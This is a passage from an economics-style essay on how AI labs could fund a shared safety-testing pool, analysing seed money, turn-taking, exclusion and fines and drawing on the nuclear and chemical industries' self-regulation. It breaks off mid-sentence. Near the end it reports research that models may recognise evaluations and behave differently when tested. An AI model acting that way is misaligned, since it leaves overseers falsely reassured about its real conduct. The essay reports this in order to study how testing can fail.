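A sponsor can also pay part of the bill before anyone else contributes. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested this in a real fundraising appeal in Florida. They asked six groups of 500 households each to help buy a $3,000 computer for a university research centre. The letters said that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the money. They promised half the groups a refund if their group missed its target, and told the other half that the centre would in that case spend the money on something else.

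| Seed money | Still needed | Given without a refund promise | Given with a refund promise | Share of households that gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $2,700 | $202 | $379 | 3.7% |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $805 | $863 | 6.4% |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 | 8.2% |

Donations were more than five times as high with the most seed money as with the least. The average gift rose from about $15 to $40, and more households gave. The refund promise raised total donations by 21%, through larger gifts rather than more donors. But the centre kept $1,775 from the three groups with a refund promise, compared with $2,492 from the groups without one, because two of the three missed their targets and got their money back.

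Increasing the seed money from $300 to $2,000 cost more than it raised. Across the two groups at each level, the increase took another $3,400 and brought in $2,679 more in donations. Seed money also worked about as well with a refund as without one. This is hard to explain if, as the theory holds, seed money works by ruling out an outcome where nobody gives, because a refund should already do that. List and Lucking-Reiley suggest that donors may have taken a large initial sum as a sign that the project was good.

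If labs choose independently and each programme costs 0.4, the seed money would have to cover whole programmes. If a sponsor paid for one of the three, the stable contribution rate would be 0.24 and the pool would succeed 44% of the time. If it paid for two, the labs would face a volunteer's dilemma with no tipping point and a 67% chance of success. If each programme cost 1.5, even a grant for two programmes would not be enough, because no lab would pay 1.5 for the last one. The labs would have to split the remaining cost. A grant of 1.5 would reduce an equal share from 0.75 to 0.5.

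### Taking turns

Labs that contribute staff and computing power rather than money may find it hard to split a bill, but they can take turns. Suppose Labs A, B and C run the three programmes in one round, Labs D, E and F run them in the next, and the two groups keep alternating. If any lab skips its turn, the pool ends for good. Over two rounds, each lab receives benefits worth 2 and contributes work worth 1.5, so its average net gain is 0.25 per round, the same as from splitting every bill equally.

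Whether a lab takes its turn depends on how much it cares about the next round. Let *d* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to a payoff one round ahead. A lab on duty gets *b* − *c* now and *b* in the next round, when the other team does the work. The same two payoffs then repeat, with less weight each time. If the lab skips its turn, the pool fails at once and the lab gets nothing from then on. It therefore does its duty if

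*b* − *c* + *db* ≥ 0, which is the same as *b*(1 + *d*) ≥ *c*.

With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1.5, turn-taking can work only if *d* is at least 0.5. As *d* approaches 1, the highest cost that turn-taking can support approaches 2. Above 2, the pool would cost the group more than it is worth.

The weight *d* includes the risk that the pool will end for some other reason. If a lab values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's and thinks there is a 60% chance that the pool will still exist, its *d* is 0.54 and it takes its turn. If it thinks that chance is 50%, *d* falls to 0.45 and it skips.

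The threat to end the pool is believable because, at this cost, no lab gains by contributing unless it expects others to contribute later in return. But all six labs would gain by forgiving a lapse and starting again, and a lab that counts on forgiveness has less reason to contribute when its turn comes. The labs must also agree on which team goes first. With a *d* of 0.9, the arrangement is worth a total of 2.1 to each lab in the first team and 2.9 to each lab in the second, so they might draw lots.

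In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma* (2023), Kloosterman and Mago found that people can work out such a rotation for themselves. Pairs played the volunteer's dilemma repeatedly with no fixed end, and taking turns was the dominant pattern when both players had the same cost. A pair has only one possible rotation, but six labs can form two teams of three in ten different ways, so the labs would probably need to agree on a schedule in advance.

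More labs could make taking turns easier to sustain. If twelve labs formed four teams of three, each lab would have three rounds off for every round on duty, and the required *d* would fall from 0.5 to about 0.34. But Martinez Martinez and Normann report that in experiments, cooperation in repeated dilemmas falls as players are added, even when the patience required in theory stays the same.

Labs that can share costs in every round may not need to take turns. Amir, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing*, where one volunteer is enough but several can divide the cost. A single volunteer needs no patience, because the task would fail without that player. Two volunteers need the most, since either could save half the cost by leaving the whole job to the other. The patience required then falls as more volunteers join, and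 Amir and colleagues conclude that it is best for everyone to volunteer. Similarly, if the six-lab pool with a cost of 1.5 runs only when all six labs pay 0.75 each, every lab gains 0.25 per round and needs no patience, whereas turn-taking requires a *d* of at least 0.5.

### When turn-taking breaks down

Turn-taking at a cost of 1.5 should fail if the labs know which round will be the last. The team on duty in that round would skip, because each of its labs would lose 0.5 and get nothing back later. The team before it would foresee this and skip too, and so on back to the first round. At a cost of 0.4 the problem doesn't arise, because a lab on duty gains 0.6 even in the last round.

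People do not always reason backwards like this. Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015) ran experiments on three games with a fixed number of rounds. Each player had a dominant strategy in two of the games, but turn-taking emerged in all three. They had predicted that this could happen if some participants simply preferred to cooperate. It would be risky to expect the same of a company whose managers have to justify a loss in the final year.

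One impatient lab can also end the rotation for everyone. If Lab A has a *d* of 0.4, the two rounds are worth 1.4 to it but its turn costs 1.5, so it skips. A lab might have a low *d* because it is short of money or expects to leave the market soon.

Differences in benefit cause the same problem. A lab that gains only 0.7 from the pool would get at most 1.4 over two rounds, so a turn that costs 1.5 would not be worth taking, however patient the lab was. In Kloosterman and Mago's experiment, when costs were unequal, the player with the lower cost volunteered more often, and behaviour was more mixed than when costs were equal.

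An uneven schedule could help. If Lab A, whose *d* is 0.4, served only one round in three, it would value the benefits over those rounds at 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56, just enough to cover its cost. The other five labs would have to serve slightly more than half the time. Such a schedule gives every lab a reason to claim that it is impatient or gains little from the pool.

All of these schedules also depend on the labs being able to see whether each one took its turn. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) explains that patient players can sustain many rotations in the prisoner's dilemma when they observe one another's actions perfectly, but that cooperation is harder when they don't.

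## Excluding non-members and penalising those who leave

If the six labs split the bill of 4.5 equally, each would be 0.25 better off. But if the benefit reaches everyone, a lab that stays out gains the full 1, as long as the other five keep the pool going. Whether the split works therefore depends on how many labs choose to join.

### How many labs join

Suppose the members share the bill equally and run the pool only if it leaves each of them better off.

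| Number of members | Each member pays | Each member gains | Each outsider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | no outsiders |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.125, so they don't run the pool | 0 | 0 |

A pool of six is unstable because a lab that leaves raises its gain from 0.25 to 1, as the other five still gain 0.1 each by carrying on. A pool of five is stable because if another lab left, the remaining four would have to pay 1.125 each for a benefit of 1. They would stop, and the lab that left would get 0 instead of 0.1. The sixth lab has no reason to return, since that would cut its gain from 1 to 0.25. Having no pool at all is also stable, because starting one alone would cost a lab more than it gained.

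Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if its members stay in it without anyone forcing them to. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that treaties between countries, which no third party can enforce, achieve little when many countries share a resource. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco showed in 1993 that members of similar coalitions could sometimes use their gains to pay other countries to join. Paying another lab to join the testing pool would be pointless, because a sixth member adds nothing to what five can already pay for.

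The threshold gives the pool an advantage over many environmental treaties. If one country leaves a climate agreement, the others may still cut their emissions, though by less, so the country that left still benefits. A testing pool of five labs stops completely when one leaves, which gives each member a strong reason to stay.

The stable number of members is the smallest number that can afford the bill, so it depends on the cost of a programme.

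| Cost of one programme | Total bill | Stable number of members | Each member pays | Each member gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 1.20 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.50 | 4.50 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1.75 | 5.25 | 6 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

An expensive pool keeps more members because it can't run without them. At a cost of 0.25, however, a single lab could pay for all three programmes and still gain overall, so joining becomes a volunteer's dilemma.

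At a cost of 1.5, each lab would like to be the one that stays out. Suppose the labs decide separately whether to sign, and the agreement takes effect only if at least five do. A lab gains 0.1 by signing if exactly four others sign, but loses 0.75 by signing if all five others do. If each lab signs with probability *q*, these two effects balance when

5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) × 0.1 = *q*⁵ × 0.75,

which gives *q* = 0.4. At that rate, at least five labs sign only about 4% of the time. A stable pool of five is therefore very hard to reach unless the labs can agree on which one stays out.

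### Requiring a minimum number of members

A minimum-membership clause turns an agreement into an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough parties sign. If the clause requires all six labs, a lab that refuses to sign gets 0 instead of 1, so every lab should sign. Raising the minimum from five to six raises the chance of success from about 4% to 100%, provided the labs believe the clause.

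The labs may not believe it, because if five sign and the sixth refuses, the five could write a new agreement with a minimum of five and gain 0.1 each. The sixth lab would then get 1 without contributing, so a lab that expects this should refuse to sign. One of Barrett's two models addresses this by requiring agreements to be renegotiation-proof, which means that after a breach, the members must not all prefer to drop the agreed punishment and start again. A minimum of five meets this requirement more easily than a minimum of six, because if one of the five left, the other four would lose money by continuing.

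The labs could make a minimum of six members more believable by giving an outside organiser the sole right to run the pool and forbidding it to run the pool with only five. Every lab would still have a veto. A lab that valued the pool at only 0.7 would refuse to pay 0.75, and the other five would lose a pool they could have afforded. Another lab might threaten to refuse unless the rest paid its share.

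### What a pool can withhold

If the pool can exclude outsiders completely, a lab that leaves gets 0 instead of 0.25, so all six stay and pay 0.75 each. If the pool can withhold only part of the benefit, labs stay only if that part is worth at least as much as a member's payment. To keep six labs together at a cost of 1.5 per programme, the pool must withhold 75% of the benefit. That share falls to 20% at a cost of 0.4 and to 12.5% at a cost of 0.25.

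Attracting labs one at a time can require stronger exclusion than keeping them. If two labs already share a bill of 1.2, a third would pay 0.4 to join, so it joins only if staying out would lose it at least 40% of the benefit. A pool that starts with all six labs may therefore keep them under rules too weak to have attracted the last four to a pool of two.

| Benefit of safety testing | Could a pool withhold it from outsiders? |
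|---|---|
| Test suites and software | Yes, until outsiders copy them or build their own |
| Findings about dangerous behaviour | Yes, until somebody publishes or leaks them |
| A certificate that a lab has completed the tests | Yes |
| Cheaper insurance | Yes, if insurers cooperate |
| Fewer accidents in the industry | No |
| Public trust in the industry | Mostly not |

If fewer accidents and greater public trust make up more than a quarter of the benefit, exclusion alone can't keep all six labs in a pool that costs 1.5 per programme. Nash, writing about trade associations' environmental codes for their members, notes that non-members can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits, such as the results of its lobbying. Such codes have appeared in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, so companies seem to form these schemes when they need public trust, which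 is one of the hardest benefits to keep from outsiders.

Exclusion also has drawbacks. Findings are non-rival, so withholding them from a lab wastes part of their value. An excluded lab may also be more likely to release a dangerous model. If excluding one lab raises the chance of a serious accident by 5 percentage points, and the accident would cause each of the other five labs a loss of 3, each of the five would expect to lose 0.15, which is more than the 0.1 it gains from running the pool. The excluded lab might therefore expect them to share their results after all. A pool could avoid this problem by sharing urgent findings with everyone and reserving certificates and cheaper insurance for members.

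### Penalties for leaving and laws that require joining

A penalty can replace exclusion when the benefit is hard to withhold. A fine of 0.75 removes the gain from leaving the six-lab pool, but it would have to be larger if labs sometimes escaped it. Somebody also has to impose the fine. The five remaining labs gain only 0.1 each from the pool, so if a legal dispute cost each of them more than that, they would be worse off than if they had closed the pool. Each might also wait for another to sue the leaver.

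A deposit makes enforcement easier. Suppose each lab deposits 0.75 when it joins and forfeits the money if it leaves. The other five labs can then share the forfeited deposit, receiving 0.15 each, which brings their payments back from 0.9 to 0.75. They have no reason to overlook the departure, and the lab that leaves gains nothing by it. However, a deposit does not penalise a lab that never joins.

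Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions could do this, but he warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. Countries that restrict trade also lose some of its benefits, so outsiders may doubt that they would carry out the threat.

Rewards for joining are another option. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) simulates two companies that choose between two technologies and do better if they choose different ones. They can agree in advance who takes which, but only if both accept the agreement. An outside institution spends part of a fixed budget on rewarding companies that join the agreement, and the rest on either rewarding those that keep to it or punishing those that break it.

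Rewards generally produced more coordination than punishments, though punishments did better under some conditions. When one technology was much more profitable than the other, spending more of the budget on rewards for joining reduced coordination, because less money was left to reward compliance. When the two were closer in value, coordination stayed high until more than nine tenths of the budget went to rewards for joining. A pool of labs would have to find someone to provide that budget and attract six members instead of two.

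A government could instead require every lab to join. Each lab would pay 0.75 and gain 0.25, so all six might support such a law even though each would leave a voluntary pool. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a summary of research on the chemical industry, describes this as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed on". It suggests that most companies may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the free-riding minority to comply too.

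Taxpayers would pay for enforcing such a law unless the government charged the labs. At a programme cost of 1.5, the six labs gain 1.5 in total from the pool, so a charge of more than 0.25 each would leave them worse off than having no pool. At a cost of 0.4, the total gain is 4.8, so the labs could pay much more towards enforcement and still benefit. If each programme cost more than 2, the law would force the labs into a pool that made them worse off as a group, although the public might still benefit from the testing.

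### Nuclear power plants that inspect one another

The American nuclear industry has kept every plant operator in a shared inspection scheme for more than 45 years. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO, which now has 22 members, wrote the part of the report that describes its own work.

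The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry and described how its inspections worked around 2010. INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that one inspection. Each inspection took five to six weeks, including two at the plant.

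Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% received a 1, while 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. INPO's president read out the grades to the operators' chief executives in a private room, and the head of any company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 led to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Operators paid for INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million according to how many reactors they owned, which came to about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors.

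An operator that left INPO could have lost its insurance. Operators insure their plants against damage and interruptions through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own jointly. The insurer charged less for sites with top INPO grades and expected operators to be active members. An operator that left would have had to show that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would have quickly discussed ending its cover. No operator had ever left. The insurer could therefore take cover away from a company that left, even though INPO could not stop that company from benefiting from the public trust that INPO's inspections helped to build.

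INPO could also turn to the regulator. It met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. In December 1984, its inspectors began reporting widespread safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees who slept at work. But the company's leaders kept their jobs until 1988, when INPO helped bring about their dismissal after a shutdown. Criticism from other operators evidently did not solve the problem quickly.

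In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which is based on more than a hundred interviews, Rees regards INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. Later figures are consistent with that view. INPO wrote in early 2025 that the median plant was producing more than 93% of the electricity it could, and that workers' radiation doses and accident rates were near record lows. The regulator, the NRC, placed 90 of the 95 US reactors in its highest performance category for 2025 (Nuclear News, *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors*, 2026). But INPO also reported that emergency shutdowns had risen in late 2023 and early 2024, and that the industry was struggling to meet its goal of halving serious events from their 2021 level.

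Every operator belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the industry might have improved without it. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits INPO along with the operators' own safety culture, a strong regulator and rules based on better estimates of risk. INPO itself lists the personal involvement of chief executives first among the reasons for its effectiveness.

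Shared liability may also have played a part. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, in effect made plants insure one another. If so, inspections were worth paying for because an accident at one company's plant could cost all the others money. In the six-lab pool, shared liability would raise each member's benefit, whereas a penalty would lower the payoff from staying out.

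Electric utilities did not always have this kind of support. According to the National Commission, utilities that opposed regulation of toxic coal ash relied on a voluntary plan for managing it, and the federal environmental regulator stepped back. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. One accident is weak evidence of how well voluntary plans work on average, but the commission concluded from cases like this that self-regulation should supplement government oversight, not replace it.

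### Chemical companies that inspected themselves

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care, a voluntary scheme without outside inspectors, in 1989. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, the public tended to judge all chemical companies alike. The industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made the scheme compulsory for its members. The scheme had ten guiding principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for reducing pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results.

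In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies. They used reports to the federal government on emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and products in that year. The sample included only 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

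Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, well known or focused on chemicals, since such companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than similar ones were also more likely to be members. The table shows the difference between members' and non-members' yearly improvement after 1990, using the emissions measure that allows for size and products. A negative number means members improved more slowly.

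| Comparison | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies with other companies | −0.045 | Yes |
| Members' plants with other plants | −0.021 | Yes |
| The same companies in and out of the programme | −0.070 | No |
| The same plants in and out of the programme | −0.009 | No |

These differences are small. Yearly improvement had a standard deviation of about 0.4 among companies, and the first difference is about a tenth of that. The last two comparisons remove lasting differences between companies or plants, but they depend on those that joined or left after 1990 and provide little evidence about long-standing members. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not sped up its members' progress than that it had slowed them down.

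Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, companies outside the programme increased their yearly rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by about 2 points. One possible explanation is that the programme shifted public pressure onto non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. If they were cleaner than they looked, they may have had fewer easy improvements left to make.

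The chemical industry's scheme had free riders inside it as well as outside. King and Lenox suggest that some companies used membership to protect themselves from criticism without doing much of the work. Expelling them might have helped, but by then the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the programme's requirements. Antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, also makes it difficult for companies to punish one another.

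A more favourable analysis, cited by the National Commission, credited the programme's success mainly to peer pressure from executives of leading companies, who urged others to follow the codes. Research covering 1988 to 2001 found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, but that membership reduced accidents. The programme may have been better at preventing accidents, which damage the whole industry's reputation, than at reducing routine pollution.

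### What changed when outsiders began to check

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, announced a major reform of Responsible Care in 2002. A draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the new rules. From 2005, independent auditors had to inspect members' headquarters and plants. Every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

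The published version, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. It compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification began with the change at other plants over the same period. This helps separate the effect of certification from that of new laws and technology that affected the whole industry. On average, the study found no discernible effect on emissions.

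Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

One likely reason for these results is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, not whether its emissions had reached a particular level. Certification may also have added little to existing law, since government rules covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

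Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, later took a more positive view. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the industry had responded to the criticism by adding outside checks and a system for disciplining members. He also reported evidence that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But the article he cited for this appeared in 2005, the year certification began, so it provides little evidence of what the audits achieved.

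The programme has continued to grow. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports third-party audits at nearly 1,200 member plants and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. It gives no comparison with other plants, so the fall could be due to regulation, new equipment or changes in what the plants produce.

King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry had several advantages over the chemical industry. It had far fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish those that ignored INPO. There are also few AI labs, but they compete intensely. They might not want a rival's staff to inspect their models the way nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, so a pool would probably need independent testers.

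The pool would also have to decide what a lab must do to earn its certificate. If a written testing procedure were enough, a lab could save money by skipping the difficult tests, and the certificate would be worth little to anyone else. INPO's grades affected insurance premiums because they measured how well a plant actually operated. Labs would have a similar reason to test properly if insurers or customers offered better terms for good results.

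## When contributions and results are hard to check

An insurer or customer can reward good testing only if someone can tell it from bad testing. In the example so far, the six labs have known who contributed, and three programmes have always been enough. Members of a real pool may not know whether a lab did its share, whether that lab's tests could have found a dangerous behaviour, or whether the pool prevented any harm.

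### What a pool can observe

Whether a lab did its share is the easiest question to settle, because testing leaves logs, invoices and records of staff hours, but outsiders seldom see them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for 31. The companies may have tested others privately, but outsiders cannot distinguish a lab that tests privately from one that does not test.

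Judging the quality of a test takes expertise as well as access. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, warn that common benchmarks have validity problems, so a score may not measure what people think it does. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. For example, a low score on a chemistry quiz is weak evidence that a model could not help somebody in a laboratory.

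The hardest thing to check is whether the pool prevented harm, because success means that an accident did not happen. A household that phones the power company soon sees whether the lights come back on. But suppose the chance of a serious AI accident is 10% a year without the pool and 5% with it. The chance of ten years without an accident would be 35% if the pool did nothing and 60% if it worked. A lab that started out 50% confident that the pool worked would be only 63% confident after ten years without an accident.

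### The temptation to skimp

Suppose Labs A, B and C have agreed to run the three programmes at a cost of 1.5 each. Lab A could instead hand in a report on tests it barely ran. For simplicity, assume that this sham report costs nothing and has no value to the pool. The pool detects the sham with probability *q* and, if it does, fines Lab A an amount *F*.

If the pool needs A's programme, honest work leaves A with *b* − *c*, or −0.5. A sham makes the pool fail and leaves A with −*qF*. Honest work is therefore the better choice if

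*qF* ≥ *c* − *b* = 0.5.

If the other labs have already supplied three programmes, A receives the benefit either way. By skimping it saves the whole cost, so the condition becomes

*qF* ≥ *c* = 1.5.

| Chance of catching a sham | Fine needed if the lab is pivotal | Fine needed if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 30 |

At a detection rate of 20%, the larger fine is five times the cost of a programme. Withholding payment would not be enough at that rate. If the three labs that do no testing pay each contributor 0.75, and a contributor caught shamming loses that payment, it has a reason to be honest only if it is pivotal and the pool catches at least two-thirds of shams.

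Better detection costs money too. If the pool reran one programme in five, chosen at random, and a rerun always exposed a sham, *q* would be 0.2. The reruns would cost an average of 0.9 per round, more than half of the 1.5 that the six labs gain from the pool.

Experimental evidence on rare penalties is mixed. Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, found that punishment could fail to promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely. But Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, describe an experiment on speeding in which rare, severe penalties deterred people more than frequent, mild ones with the same average cost. A lab is also more likely to cut corners than to fake a whole programme. Leaving out the hardest third of the tests would save it 0.5 and might be much harder for the pool to detect.

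### Fining honest labs by mistake

If the pool also fines honest labs by mistake, with probability *a*, an honest lab expects to pay *aF*, so the term *qF* in both conditions becomes (*q* − *a*)*F*. With *q* at 20% and *a* at 10%, the fines needed double to 5 and 15. Even at a fine of 5, each of the three contributors would expect to lose 0.5 to false alarms. Their combined loss of 1.5 would equal the group's entire gain from the pool. The pool could share the fines among the other members, but they would then profit from false accusations.

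In this formula, fining an honest lab weakens the incentive as much as missing a dishonest one, and people seem to respond that way. Markussen and colleagues had 390 economics students in Copenhagen each divide 20 points between themselves and a group project, with a fine for points they kept. When the fine was large enough to make giving worthwhile and the experimenters made no mistakes, students gave an average of 17.3 points. They gave less when the probability of a mistake was 25% or 50%, and wrongful fines reduced giving about as much as missed ones. Students were willing to pay more to prevent wrongful fines than missed ones, but the extra amount only matched the difference in their expected earnings.

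False alarms can also lead members to punish one another wastefully. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) put 339 students in Sydney into groups of three for 50 rounds. In some groups, each contribution had a 10% chance of appearing to the others as a refusal to contribute. Members of some groups could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each token spent took three from the target under standard punishment and six under severe punishment.

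| Punishment available | Average earnings with accurate records | Average earnings with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Standard | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| Severe | 25.45 | 23.48 |

With standard punishment, groups earned significantly less when records were unreliable. Groups with both unreliable records and standard punishment also earned less than groups with unreliable records and no punishment, although that difference was not significant in a simple comparison of groups. This was partly because people who were punished despite contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. All the errors in this experiment made contributors look like free riders. In a testing pool, free riders would probably look like contributors more often than the reverse, because a sham contribution can pass for a real one.

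Better information and joint decisions both seem to help. In *Self-governance in noisy social dilemmas*, most participants paid a modest price for accurate information about the others, and groups did substantially better when they had that option. Ambrus and Greiner (2019) found in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* that majority votes on whom to punish led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, even with unreliable records. Labs could also vote on penalties, though rivals might vote against one another for other reasons.

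### When closing the pool is the only penalty

Unreliable checks are especially harmful to turn-taking, because it has no fines and relies on the threat of ending the pool. With two alternating teams and a cost of 1.5, turn-taking worked only if *d*, the weight a lab gives to the next round, was at least 0.5, even when everyone could see a skipped turn.

Now suppose that a sham has only a 20% chance of discovery, and that nobody notices otherwise that the round produced nothing useful. Honest work still costs a lab on duty 0.5 more than it gets back in that round. It is worthwhile only if

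*d* × (extra chance that a sham closes the pool) × (value of the pool from the next round on) ≥ 0.5.

The required *d* rises from 0.5 to 0.90, or to 0.93 if the checks also wrongly accuse 1% of honest contributors. If they wrongly accuse 4%, no amount of patience is enough, because the pool is likely to close by mistake before contributors have benefited enough from being honest. Suspending the pool for a few rounds would waste less than closing it for good, but it would be a weaker threat.

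Cartels have a similar difficulty. In Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), firms cannot tell whether prices have fallen because a member cheated or because demand was weak, so price wars break out even when everyone has kept to the agreement. Radner, Myerson and Maskin's *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (1986) describes partners who see only whether their project succeeded. If they discount the future at all, they fall short of the best joint result, however patient they are.

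A group loses less if the evidence points to a particular member, since it can penalise that member and carry on. A testing pool should therefore check each lab's programme separately instead of judging only the overall result. It also helps if all members use the same checks. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) models firms that share computer security information. A common assessment of who has cooperated, even an imperfect one, lets them agree when to start and stop punishing.

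### How doubt lowers the expected benefit

Labs that doubt the tests will expect less from the pool. If they believe that three completed programmes have an 80% chance of being useful, *b* falls from 1 to 0.8. Six labs that split a bill of 4.5 would still pay 0.75 each, so each would expect to gain 0.05 instead of 0.25. If the chance fell below 75%, the pool would cost the labs more than they expected to get from it.

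Doubt about the tests discourages labs that choose independently, just as a low risk of disaster does. At a cost of 0.25, they stop contributing when confidence in the tests falls below about 72%, the same limit as for the risk of disaster, although the group would still expect a total benefit of about 4.3 from programmes that cost 0.75.

Doubt also makes skimping more tempting. When *b* is 0.8, a pivotal lab has less to lose if the pool fails, so the expected fine, *qF*, must be 0.7 instead of 0.5. At a detection rate of 20%, the required fine rises from 2.5 to 3.5. If the pool keeps the old fine, some labs may do worse work, which would justify the other labs' doubts.

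### What outside evaluations have achieved

Most published evidence about AI models comes from the companies that built them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers did 68% of these evaluations internally. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that public reports on outside audits were inconsistent, and that many system cards gave little detail about the methods.

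A sound test prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public evidence of how companies and policymakers responded to outside evaluations. They extracted 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer and could indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

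The researchers classified 179 of the findings as significant risks. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

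Companies did not necessarily ignore 86% of the risks, since they may have fixed some problems quietly or announced fixes without mentioning the evaluator. But much like the researchers, other members of a pool could not tell whether a finding had made anyone safer. With a programme cost of 1.5, the labs need at least three quarters of the promised benefit to materialise, and the public record gives them little reason to be confident that it will.

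Companies have promised outsiders more access, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results are useful. Timing is one problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside tests have often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests can miss weaknesses in the company's own monitoring and dangers that arise while it uses a model internally.

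A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. They argue that if a model acts strategically, can tell a test from real use, and pursues only outcomes in real use, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of what it will do later. Tests are more informative when a model cannot tell them from real use. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, report direct evidence that leading models can sometimes recognise an evaluation and detect its purpose. A lab could therefore complete its testing programme honestly and still give the pool false reassurance.

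### Independent testers

The pool could hire outside testers instead of relying on its members' reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' own industry body, says that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, provide methodological independence and add expertise. Testers are less useful if they depend on the goodwill of the labs they assess. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It sets five conditions:

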